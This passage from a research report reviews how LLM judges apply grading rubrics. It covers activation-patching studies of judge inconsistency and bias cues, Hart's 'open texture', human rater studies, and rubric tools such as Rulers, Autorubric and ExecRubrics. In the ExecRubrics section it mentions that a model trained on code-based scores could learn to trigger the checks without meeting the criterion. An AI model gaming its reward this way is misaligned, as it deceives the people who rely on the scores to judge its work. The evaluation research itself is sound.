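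The features are hard to interpret. Of Gemma 3's 140 distinct features, 113 had automatic descriptions, and the largest recognizable groups concerned numbers (36 features) and computer code (21). Only a few descriptions related to the quality of a text. However, a small language model wrote the descriptions from examples of general web text, which may not reveal what a feature does during grading. Features for numbers are also unsurprising when the model is about to write a digit.

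The results show that the information is available just before the judge answers, but not that the judge uses it, because the researchers did not alter any features to see whether the score changed.

### One judgment, several answer formats

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., May 2026) investigates the source of a familiar inconsistency in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

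The models judged grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, the helpfulness of replies and the positivity of reviews, once on a scale of 1 to 5 and once with labels such as "Yes" and "No". For each format, the researchers used a fast approximation of patching to find the connections that most affected the answer. They call the connections shared by both formats the "latent evaluator" and those specific to one format the "task formatter". The shared connections were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the format-specific ones were mostly near the output.

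To test whether the shared part determines the judgment, the researchers recorded its activations while the model gave a text a high rating. They then copied these activations into a run in which the same model was about to give a negative label. The table shows how often the answer became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
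| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B uses the same internal judgment for a rating and a yes-or-no answer. If so, the conflicting answers about the boy and the lake could come from the step that turns a judgment into words, and comparing judges across formats would partly measure that step. That step may also explain why a judge's scores change when a rubric uses letters instead of numbers, but the study did not test letter scales.

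The transfer worked much less well in the other four models, succeeding more than half the time in only 2 of 19 cases. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the formatters in these models did not accept the copied pattern, but acknowledge that the judgment itself may depend on the format. Their explanation of inconsistent scores is therefore well supported for one small model and tentative for the rest.

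Another of their experiments is relevant to the halo pattern. They took the average difference in activations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and added twice that difference to the model's activations while it rated entailment. Qwen2.5-7B's average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94, and the same change raised helpfulness ratings to nearly 5. In a control on Gemma 3 12B, random changes of equal size lowered ratings instead, so a general disturbance to the activations doesn't explain the effect.

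These models apparently have a common internal scale from bad to good. A judge could assess grammar and logic separately and then place both results on that scale, so the scale doesn't prove a halo effect. But finding a shared judgment inside a model is also no evidence that the model assessed the criteria separately.

### Whether criteria and cues have separate effects

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested more directly whether models represent criteria separately. They used 25 small open models and essays from a Taiwanese test of academic English, which human raters score on criteria such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. They had a larger model damage good essays on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters checked the results. They then averaged the difference in activations between the good and damaged versions to get a direction for each criterion.

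In the two longer writing tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct. The researchers shifted the activations along a direction while the model scored a damaged essay. If the directions controlled the criteria separately, a shift along the grammar direction should change the score of an essay with damaged grammar much more than a shift along the vocabulary direction. The matching direction's effect was only about 2% larger, and none of the ten reliably measured comparisons showed a detectable difference.

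This suggests that a model can represent criteria separately without using them separately. However, each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of essays, and none of the 25 models was trained to follow instructions. Models that people use as judges may behave differently.

Irrelevant cues can also change a judge's score by shifting its activations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details to answers, such as a label attributing the answer to the old model GPT-2 or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. In three open judges, each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present restored the original score. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

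These directions show that a cue can change a score through an identifiable part of the model's computation, which fits the view that judges both assess content and match cues. They don't show how often cues matter, because the researchers derived them only from cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score.

Together, the studies by Vasava and Jiang, Haldar and colleagues, and Feldhus and colleagues make it unlikely that these judges simply map surface features to scores. The judges respond to errors that can be found only by checking the source article, their activations predict expert ratings far better than surface statistics do, and at least one judge uses the same judgment for different answer formats.

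None of these studies shows a judge applying the text of a rubric as a rule. Vasava and Jiang used a single prompt for each judge, and Haldar and colleagues never varied the wording of a criterion. Feldhus and colleagues used no rubric, only one-line questions such as how grammatically acceptable a sentence is. Rewording those questions changed the connections they found about as much as using different examples did. But the rewording kept the meaning, so it tested whether the connections stay the same across wordings, not whether the judge responds to a change in the criterion.

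All three studies also recorded ratings that the models gave immediately. The judges that did best when a written standard conflicted with their own knowledge, such as GPT-5, reason at length before answering, and outside researchers can't inspect their activations.

### The missing experiment

Behavioural studies such as Uyar's and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* have changed or reversed criteria and recorded the verdicts. Studies of model internals have traced how a change in the graded text affects a score. No published study appears to have changed what a criterion requires and traced the effect through the model.

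A simple experiment on the dose criterion uses two versions of the rubric, one with a maximum dose of 4 grams and the other with 3 grams. It also uses two replies that differ only in which of these figures they give.

| | Reply says 4 grams | Reply says 3 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric says 4 grams | met | not met |
| Rubric says 3 grams | not met | met |

No single figure in the rubric or the reply determines the verdict, so the judge has to relate the two. If P(r, a) is the probability of "met" when the rubric requires r grams and the reply gives a grams, the strength of this relation is

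I = [P(4, 4) − P(3, 4)] − [P(4, 3) − P(3, 3)]

A judge that always follows the rubric has I = (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2. If the judge is merely stricter under one rubric, or merely prefers one of the replies, I is 0.

Patching would then show how the judge relates the dose in the rubric to the dose in the reply. The experimenter would run the judge with the 4-gram rubric and copy the activations for the required dose into a run with the 3-gram rubric. If the rubric controls the verdict, this should change "not met" to "met" for the reply that says 4 grams, and "met" to "not met" for the reply that says 3 grams. Repeating the test layer by layer would show where in the model the two doses are compared. Using both fluent and clumsy replies would show whether good writing weakens the effect.

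A judge could pass this version by checking whether the same digit appears twice. A criterion such as "recommends no more than 4 grams" would be harder, because a reply that recommends 3 grams should pass even though it doesn't contain a 4. The experiment would also have to keep the cases where the verdict stays wrong. These could show whether the requirement never reached the comparison, or reached it but was outweighed by a general impression of the reply.

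Much of the material already exists in Uyar's families of rubrics. Uyar tested them on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the five models that Feldhus and colleagues traced. Both models judged some families correctly and failed on others, so an experimenter could compare their successes with their failures.

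## What a written criterion leaves open, for people and for models

In the medicine rubric, the dose is easy to check, but whether a reply uses "plain language" depends on what the grader counts as plain. Most rubrics contain terms like this, which leads to a serious objection to the whole question of whether LLM judges follow their rubrics:

1. A rubric is not an algorithm. Its terms are general, so some texts neither clearly meet a criterion nor clearly fail it.
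2. In those cases the grader has to choose a reading, and the words of the rubric don't dictate which one.
3. Human raters do the same, and they also rely on general impressions and on standards that the rubric never mentions.
4. Failing to execute a rubric is therefore no special fault of models.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the classic case for the first two points in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty about where a general word stops applying "open texture", a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

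Adding rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because those rules also use general words. Hart gives two reasons why no rule can settle every case in advance. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but not whether it matters more than children's toys, so whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice.

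Rubric writers are in the same position. Someone who asks for plain language probably wants to avoid medical jargon, but may never have considered a reply that uses "hepatotoxic" and immediately explains it.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness in such terms. An ambiguous term has several meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with unclear limits. A definition can remove the ambiguity by stating which kind of harm counts, but the grader must still decide how much harm is enough.

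### What trained raters do when the scale doesn't fit

Human graders don't apply scales mechanically either. *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (Thorndike, 1920) documented halo effects in human ratings. Erdosy (2001) cites a later finding by Vaughan that essay raters, unlike computers, don't apply one fixed grid to every essay, even when they have descriptions of the score levels.

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied how this happens. Four experienced raters graded 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions, and said aloud what they were thinking. They used a rating scale to score task fulfilment, presentation, organisation and grammar, each from 0 to 5. By two measures, the raters followed the scale. Of their 3,747 comments during scoring, 89% concerned features that the scale names, and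 the scores of any two raters correlated at between 0.71 and 0.91.

They had more trouble with texts that the scale didn't cover. In one task, candidates had to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, but two explained why they should win it instead. Under task fulfilment, a score of 1 was only for texts that were "entirely inappropriate" to the context or mostly incomprehensible. These two were easy to understand but off the point.

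- Rater 1 gave both texts a 1, while remarking that this seemed rather harsh.
- Rater 2 gave the first a 2 and the second a 3, apparently in part because the second was longer.
- Rater 3 raised no concern about relevance in either text.
- Rater 4 marked down only the second for it.

The raters' training and written guidelines had covered relevance and encouraged tolerance. Rater 2 even consulted the guidelines before largely setting them aside.

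Another text was good but very short. Rater 3 found that it fitted the description of a 4 for task fulfilment, but felt that a 4 "should have more in it", although the scale doesn't cover length or the number of ideas. She looked for somewhere else to take marks off and eventually lowered the presentation score, citing a couple of spelling errors. If an LLM judge did this, it would count as matching a cue, here length, and giving an unfaithful explanation.

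Lumley concludes that raters form an overall impression of a text and use the wording of the scale mainly to justify their scores. The study probably makes this look more common than it is, because Lumley chose texts that had previously received surprising scores. But it shows that experienced, reliable raters sometimes work this way.

### Judges and raters given the same criteria

If unwritten standards shape human scores, judges that see only the written criteria may disagree with people in a consistent direction. Rao and Callison-Burch found this pattern in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compares judges with human ratings on nine samples from seven public datasets.

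In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs. The study also included two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which assign probabilities to the permitted answers without writing text. Every judge received the same wording for each criterion, with no examples.

Seven of the panels use mostly ordered levels. For these, Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa:

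κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives level i and the other level j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Because the difference between levels is squared, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The table shows averages for Jev and the three LLM judges. The human label is the raters' average, rounded to a whole level.

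| Texts | Judges with one another | Judges with the human label | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Topical-Chat replies (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
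| PersonaChat replies (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven panels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This alone doesn't show that the judges misread the criteria, because even two perfect judges would agree completely with each other and less well with labels that contain random errors. On four of the six panels that allow the comparison, the judges also matched the label better than one rater matched the others.

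Random errors don't explain the direction of the disagreement well, though. On six of the seven panels, all four judges gave lower scores on average than the raters did. The gap remained when the judges reasoned at high effort, and when Rao and Callison-Burch replaced them with each company's next tier of model, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. They didn't test any flagship models.

The gap was largest for the learners' essays. Human labels put 36.3% of the scores in the top two of five levels, and no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. Luna matched the label exactly 14.1% of the time, DeepSeek 15.0% and Gemini 29.8%, while the two raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Adding one level to every score raised Luna's figure to 46.8% and Gemini's to 59.6%, so much of the disagreement came from the judges being consistently stricter. Some of the gap came from rounding half levels up, which raised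 the labels by 0.23 on average. Gemini still scored about half a level lower than the unrounded ratings, and Luna and DeepSeek scored about a whole level lower.

### Conventions that the text leaves out

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have relied on conventions that the rubric left out, while the judges read it literally. Their clearest example is the grammar scale for the essays, whose levels differ only in whether errors occur "throughout" or are "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no".

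The essays came from students in grades 8 to 12 who were learning English, and the raters' training could have taught them how many errors are "many" for that group. The LLM judges had only the criterion's wording and a note that level 5 means "native-like facility". Both raters gave one essay a 2 for grammar, but every LLM judge gave it a 1. Gemini cited errors in virtually every clause, which is a fair reading of "throughout".

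The three LLM judges matched between 1.6% and 19.0% of the grammar labels. They matched between 35.8% and 44.6% of the cohesion labels, compared with 45.3% for the raters. The cohesion levels mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional words.

Raters seem to have interpreted the same wording differently in two sets of dialogues. The criterion for an engaging reply was identical in both, but raters gave the top level 59.4% of the time for PersonaChat and 34.7% for Topical-Chat. The judges scored about a level too low on PersonaChat and only slightly too low on Topical-Chat. If raters compared each reply with others in the same set, a judge given one reply at a time would have had no access to their standard. Another possible reason for the difference is that Topical-Chat replies draw on facts, and the description of the top level mentions interesting facts.

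Sometimes the label conflicts with fairly clear rubric text. One long answer stated that an SD card needs no power supply, yet two of three raters chose "entirely accurate". All the LLM judges chose "partially accurate" and identified the false claim, so the low agreement in this case points to a problem with the label rather than the judges.

The study can't confirm this explanation, because Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions after looking at the judges' errors and didn't test adding them to the prompt. Besides their reluctance to give top scores, the judges might share habits from similar training data. Rao and Callison-Burch also wrote their own versions of the rubrics for the judges on the seven panels with ordered levels. They checked the raters' original instructions only for the essays, so elsewhere those instructions may have included some of the supposedly unwritten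 conventions.

The Decider is the strongest counterexample. Given the same wording and the same essays, it matched 51.0% of the labels in one of its two formats, almost as many as a human rater. Nothing disclosed about its training explains this. Either the wording was enough for a model to infer the raters' standard, or the Decider had learned a similar standard elsewhere.

Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same criteria to untrained people. If those people scored as low as the judges, the likely cause would be conventions missing from the criteria. If they scored like the trained raters, the problem would more likely be the judges themselves.

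### Matching the labels without reading the text

Agreement with people is also hard to interpret when a grader can achieve it without reading the text. Giving every HelpSteer2 reply the same scores matched 60.0% of the labels, more than any LLM judge did. On LFQA, a baseline that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1%. Luna matched 71.6%, Gemini 67.4% and DeepSeek 65.0%, none significantly different from the baseline.

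The judges still scored higher than the baselines. On HelpSteer2, their average kappa was 0.31, while guessing a constant level gives 0. On LFQA, their kappas were between 0.43 and 0.51, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The baselines also had an unfair advantage, because Rao and Callison-Burch fitted them to the same labels they were predicting.

HelpSteer2's criterion for correctness covers errors and missing facts, yet the correctness labels correlate at 0.94 with the labels for overall helpfulness. Some correlation is natural, but a value this high suggests that the raters barely separated the two, as in the halo pattern. If so, a judge that followed the criterion and checked only the facts would lose agreement with the labels.

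### Three different failures

A low agreement score can therefore combine three kinds of disagreement. Suppose a reply uses the word "hepatotoxic" but explains it. Raters mark the "plain language" criterion as met, and a judge marks it "not met".

| Possible cause | How the judge reached "not met" |
|---|---|
| The judge didn't apply the criterion | The reply had the wrong dose, and a poor overall impression lowered every score |
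| The judge applied it literally | "Hepatotoxic" is not a plain word, whether or not the reply explains it |
| The judge interpreted it differently | The judge had in mind a patient who reads poorly, and the raters had in mind an average adult |

Only the first is a failure to use the rubric. A literal judge follows the rubric's wording even where the raters make an exception to serve its purpose. When the judge and the raters interpret the rubric differently, the wording allows both readings, and whoever wrote it has to say which is right. The SD card answer looks like literal reading, and the grammar scale looks more like a difference in interpretation.

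Rewriting the rubric can help tell these causes apart. If the new version says that explained technical terms are acceptable, or describes the intended reader, a judge whose verdict depended on that point should reach a different verdict, while a judge that was reacting to the wrong dose should reach the same one.

### Strictness as a design choice

Hart's vehicle rule prompted a famous dispute about reading rules literally. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and is uncertain only at its edges. The legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that wording alone never decides a case, and gave the example of a military truck that people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but excluding it seems to miss the point of the rule. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sees a deeper disagreement about how formal law is and whether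 the commitment to formality can vary.

The people who deploy an LLM judge can decide how strictly it should follow the wording of its rubric. Hart's chapter explains that strict rules are predictable and people can apply them without asking for a ruling, but they fix the outcome of unforeseen cases before anyone knows the details. Looser standards leave room for sensible exceptions but make outcomes less certain. A strict reading makes sense when thousands of exam answers must receive comparable marks. It makes less sense when it denies credit to a safe medical reply whose form the rubric's author didn't foresee.

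A judge that reads a criterion literally can also score a reply higher than people do. Under one criterion for the USR replies, a reply only has to be understandable, whether or not it is otherwise well formed. Human raters often failed replies that contradicted themselves, but the judges usually passed them, as the criterion's wording seems to require. Similarly, a judge told to look only for false claims about a dose could pass a reply that discusses the wrong medicine and never mentions the dose.

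The size of the effect depends on how well the wording fits the purpose. Let f be the share of texts that defeat the purpose of a criterion, u the share that defeat it but satisfy the wording, and o the share that serve the purpose but break the wording. A perfectly literal judge then reports

failure rate = f − u + o

If f is 10%, u is 4% and o is 1%, the judge's reported failure rate is 7%, although 10% of the texts fail in the sense that matters. For a different criterion, o could be larger than u, and the reported rate would be too high. Collecting more texts doesn't correct the error in either case.

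Gur-Arieh and colleagues also treat the handling of unclear terms as a design choice. They suggest that systems could show several interpretations, or let users ask for a more conservative or permissive one. When a model instead settles on one meaning of a term that reasonably has several, they call it ambiguity collapse. They discuss an experiment in which models applying the same written principle disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. They argue that complete agreement might be worse, because it would suggest that only one reading exists. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often ambiguity collapse causes harm. But it gives a reason not to treat agreement among the judges, on the essays or elsewhere, as evidence that they found the right reading.

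### Where the objection fails

A rubric can be more open to interpretation in some parts than in others. Terms such as "plain language" and "many errors" have open texture, so graders must interpret them. A criterion about the correct dose leaves much less to interpret, and a cap that limits the total to 3 leaves almost nothing.

Hart compared judging to scoring a game to answer people who concluded from open texture that rules don't bind judges. In an ordinary game the scorer's ruling is final and some calls are debatable, but the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning that the scorer isn't free to ignore. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". An LLM judge that awards the 5 points to an answer with a dose ten times too high is exercising that kind of discretion, even though "plain language"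 may be hard to define.

Even a criterion that is open to interpretation rules out some reasons for a verdict. A judge may read "plain language" strictly or generously, but neither reading makes it relevant that someone labelled the author an expert. In the worst failures described earlier in the report, judges relied on something the criterion ruled out. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B chose whichever biography came first, or why Qwen3-235B followed a label about the author's education.

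The claim about human raters is also accurate as a description. Lumley's raters rewarded length, compared texts with one another and found reasons for their scores afterwards. But this shows only that people and models can share a fault. Rater 3's treatment of the short text is a poor way to apply the scale, whether a person or a model does it.

Institutions that rely on human raters also have ways to limit the damage. In the Australian test, raters received training, two raters graded every performance, and a statistical model adjusted scores for each rater's harshness. Lumley found that training helps raters learn the institution's interpretation, though the failed guidelines on relevance show that training has limits. The institution can also ask a rater to defend a score, overrule the score, or stop employing the rater.

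For Hart, one sign that people are following a rule is that they cite it to justify their actions when challenged and criticise departures from it. Such justifications are weaker evidence that an LLM judge is following its rubric, because it can write a plausible one for a wrong verdict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that an institution's interpretation of a term usually has an identifiable author and a procedure for contesting it, and that model decisions typically lack both. Developers could supply these by publishing the rubric, naming someone responsible for it and allowing appeals. Until they do, comparing an LLM judge with human raters leaves out much of what makes the human system acceptable.

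A second LLM judge is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the items where Jev made its most confident errors, using the seven panels with ordered levels. They gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be correct literal readings that the human labels count as wrong. Even so, a developer who treated the judges' agreement as confirmation would rarely discover that the raters had understood the criterion differently.

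## Writing rubrics that leave fewer decisions to the judge

Some terms in a rubric will always need interpretation, but many of the failures described earlier came from steps that need none. Judges picked winners when the rule for combining scores allowed no winner, and they changed their verdicts when someone swapped a label. If a judge can't reliably carry out a rule, the obvious remedy is to have software do whatever is computable and leave the model small questions whose answers are easy to check.

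Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) give the usual argument for leaving fewer decisions to the judge in *Prosa*, a test of chatbots on Brazilian Portuguese conversations. A pass-or-fail verdict on one criterion is simpler to obtain than a single overall score, which requires a strong judge because the model has to merge many considerations into one number. Developers who can retrain their judge could also train it on contradictory policies, but a rewritten rubric works with any judge.

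### The medicine rubric rewritten

The new version keeps the original points and cap, but the judge sees neither and only answers three yes-or-no questions. The first question includes the correct dose because judges are much less reliable when they have to work out the answer themselves.

| Question for the judge | Quotation required with a "yes" | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply give the maximum as 4 grams in 24 hours, and no other maximum? | The sentence that gives the maximum | 5 for "yes" |
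| Does the reply warn that taking more than the maximum can damage the liver? | The warning | 3 for "yes" |
| Does the reply use a medical term without explaining it? | The unexplained term | 2 for "no" |

The third question looks for a fault because a judge can quote an unexplained term but can't quote the absence of one.

Software then does the rest. It removes any note about the reply's author or date before the judge sees it, and confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the reply. Let d, w and p be 1 if the reply earns the points for dose, warning and plain language, and 0 if not. The total is

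5 + 3w + 2p, if d = 1

min(3, 3w + 2p), if d = 0

A fluent reply with a liver warning and the wrong dose now gets exactly 3, provided the three answers are right.

Writing the cap as code also exposes an ambiguity in the original wording, "if the dose is wrong", which may or may not cover a reply that gives no dose. The formula treats a missing dose the same as a wrong one. An author who wants to treat them differently has to add a question. Either way, the judge no longer has to decide this for each reply.

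The quotation check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports the verdict. For example, a judge could quote "Adults can take 4 grams at a time", which contains the right number but would be dangerous advice. But a person can check one quoted sentence much faster than a whole reply.

### Rulers: a locked checklist and checked quotations

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (January 2026), Hong, Yao and colleagues built a similar system, Rulers, for scoring essays, summaries and short descriptions of data. It has three stages.

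1. **Lock the rubric.** A language model turns the written rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under traits such as organisation, with rules about what evidence each item needs. The software stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Every text then faces the same checklist.
2. **Score with evidence.** The software numbers the sentences of the text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes numbered sentences in support. The software checks the quotations and computes a score for each trait.
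3. **Calibrate.** A regression learns from 200 human-scored texts how to turn the trait scores into an overall score. A second step matches the spread of the results to the spread of human scores.

For a trait with n items and marks dⱼ, the software first computes

μ = Σ dⱼ / 2n

and stretches the result over the trait's scale. Five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give μ = 0.6, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

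Hong and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) on four datasets. Rulers agreed with human scores better than four other methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. Those methods were not calibrated, so the fairer comparison is with a judge that gives one direct score and is calibrated on the same 200 texts as Rulers. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappas for GPT-4o mini.

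| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by English learners (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Descriptions of data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Calibration explains only part of the gain. Even this comparison favours Rulers somewhat, because its regression could weight several trait scores to fit the human raters, while the calibrated direct method had only one number to adjust. Dropping the quotations lowered kappa by only 0.02 to 0.05, which is within the margin of error on each dataset. The quotations are probably useful mainly because they let people audit the scores.

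The calibration stage suits rubrics whose raters followed unwritten conventions, such as how many errors count as "many" for an English learner. It would be a mistake for the medicine rubric, whose author has stated the weights and the cap, because a regression fitted to human scores would replace that rule with the raters' scoring habits, including any preference for fluent replies.

Locking a checklist also keeps the same reading of the rubric in use each time, but that reading may be wrong. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times, it kept the rubric's main traits but varied the evidence rules considerably, so someone still has to read the checklist before locking it.

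### Fixing the evidence before the preference

Rulers scores one text at a time. Tapwal and colleagues tested an evidence-first protocol that applies a similar idea to pairs of texts. It forbids changes to the judge's notes and quotations once scoring begins, so the judge can't choose evidence to fit a preference it has already stated.

In one of their experiments, judges saw a pair of summaries with the source labels swapped, gave a verdict, and then saw the correct labels. The summaries hadn't changed, so the verdict shouldn't have either. Judges that gave a direct verdict revised it in 76% to 85% of cases, and judges with a list of criteria did so in 76% to 82%. Judges using the evidence-first protocol did so in 5% to 22%.

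The protocol may be less stable on summaries that really differ in quality. The prompts also displayed the labels while the judge wrote its notes, so the labels could have influenced the evidence. Removing the labels beforehand, as in the rewritten medicine rubric, is simpler and safer when the criteria don't depend on them.

### Autorubric: one criterion per prompt

Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric (March 2026) sends each criterion to each judge in a separate prompt, so three judges and ten criteria require 30 calls. The judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and gives a short reason. For criteria with several levels, the software shuffles the options and assigns points by option, not by position in the list. It then combines the judges' votes and computes the weighted sum.

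A "cannot assess" option lets the judge avoid guessing, but the rubric's author has to decide how to score it. Suppose a reply to the medicine question earns the points for dose and warning, but the judge can't assess its language. The reply earns 8 of 8 points if the software skips the language criterion, or 8 of 10 if it counts that criterion as a zero.

Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of 819 human verdicts on chemistry exam answers, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%, so good rubric software does not replace training data where there is plenty of it.

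A second test used 100 artificial conversations, some designed to sound natural but be factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87.0% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Those four criteria are also vaguer than factual accuracy, so the difference in exact matches can't be attributed entirely to the yes-or-no format.

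Rao and Callison-Burch used the same conversations to test the safeguards. Compared with a bare setup, shuffled options and marked examples raised exact matches with the labels by 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of judge mattered far more, since with the safeguards the three models matched 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% of the labels, respectively.

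Unlike these tests, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared separate prompts with a single prompt for the whole rubric, using three newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Its main findings, including the judges' shared errors, were the same either way. In Sunkavalli's essay study, however, separate prompts halved the halo effect. Separate prompts seem to make criterion scores more independent of each other, but not necessarily more accurate.

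### ExecRubrics: criteria as programs

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, August 2026) removes the judge from scoring entirely. A strong model reads each criterion once and writes a Python function that scores any reply on it. Software runs the functions and adds up the results. A program can include conditions that a weighted sum can't express, such as a penalty for recommending amoxicillin that applies only when the user mentions a penicillin allergy.

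GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three versions of the programs, with and without language-processing tools. The test was to pick the better of two texts, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 choosing without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B judging each criterion | 52% | 76% | 62% |
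| Best of the nine programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, 192 times faster than the Qwen judge. The accuracy figures overstate how good the programs are, because the best of the nine was chosen by its score on the test data, and that score is partly luck. The Qwen judge was also a weak baseline. On ArgQuality, a collection of arguments, the smaller Qwen3-14B reached 90.4% when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, where the criteria concern medical content, the best program did little better than guessing.

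The code that GPT-5.5 wrote for "cogency", meaning whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion, explains how a program can do well on arguments. It awards up to 10 points, as follows:

- 1 point for at least 40 words
- 2 points for a conclusion word such as "therefore" or "should"
- 2 points for two or more words that signal reasons, such as "because"
- 2 points for two or more linking words or phrases
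- 1 point each for a word that suggests evidence, a word such as "however", and enough overlap with the question's vocabulary

The function doesn't check whether the reasons support the conclusion. A text with the right connecting words can earn all 10 points even if its reasons are irrelevant. The function also matches "so" inside other words, so "person" counts as a conclusion.

This program applies its rule perfectly, but the rule is a list of textual cues. Moving a criterion into code doesn't guarantee that the program measures that criterion. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to trigger the checks without meeting the criterion. But anyone who reads the code can find and fix the fault, which isn't possible with a judge's hidden preference for "therefore".

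### When a single prompt did better

The strongest evidence against breaking rubrics up comes from RAND, an American research organization. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, published in April, compared five ways of grading:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt with the whole rubric, one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
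- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to one item per prompt, and software adds the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** OpenAI's o4-mini splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and software tunes the weights on model-written examples.
- **Prompt optimization:** software called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce errors on model-written examples.

The judges scored 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers about biology techniques, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences. Experts had scored all of them. The judges' error was the average distance between their scores and the expert scores, as a fraction of the scale's range, so an error of 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 6 is half a point.

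The table shows the error with a single rubric and then after splitting it. The first two tasks used criteria decomposition and the last two used a list of items.

| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
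| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
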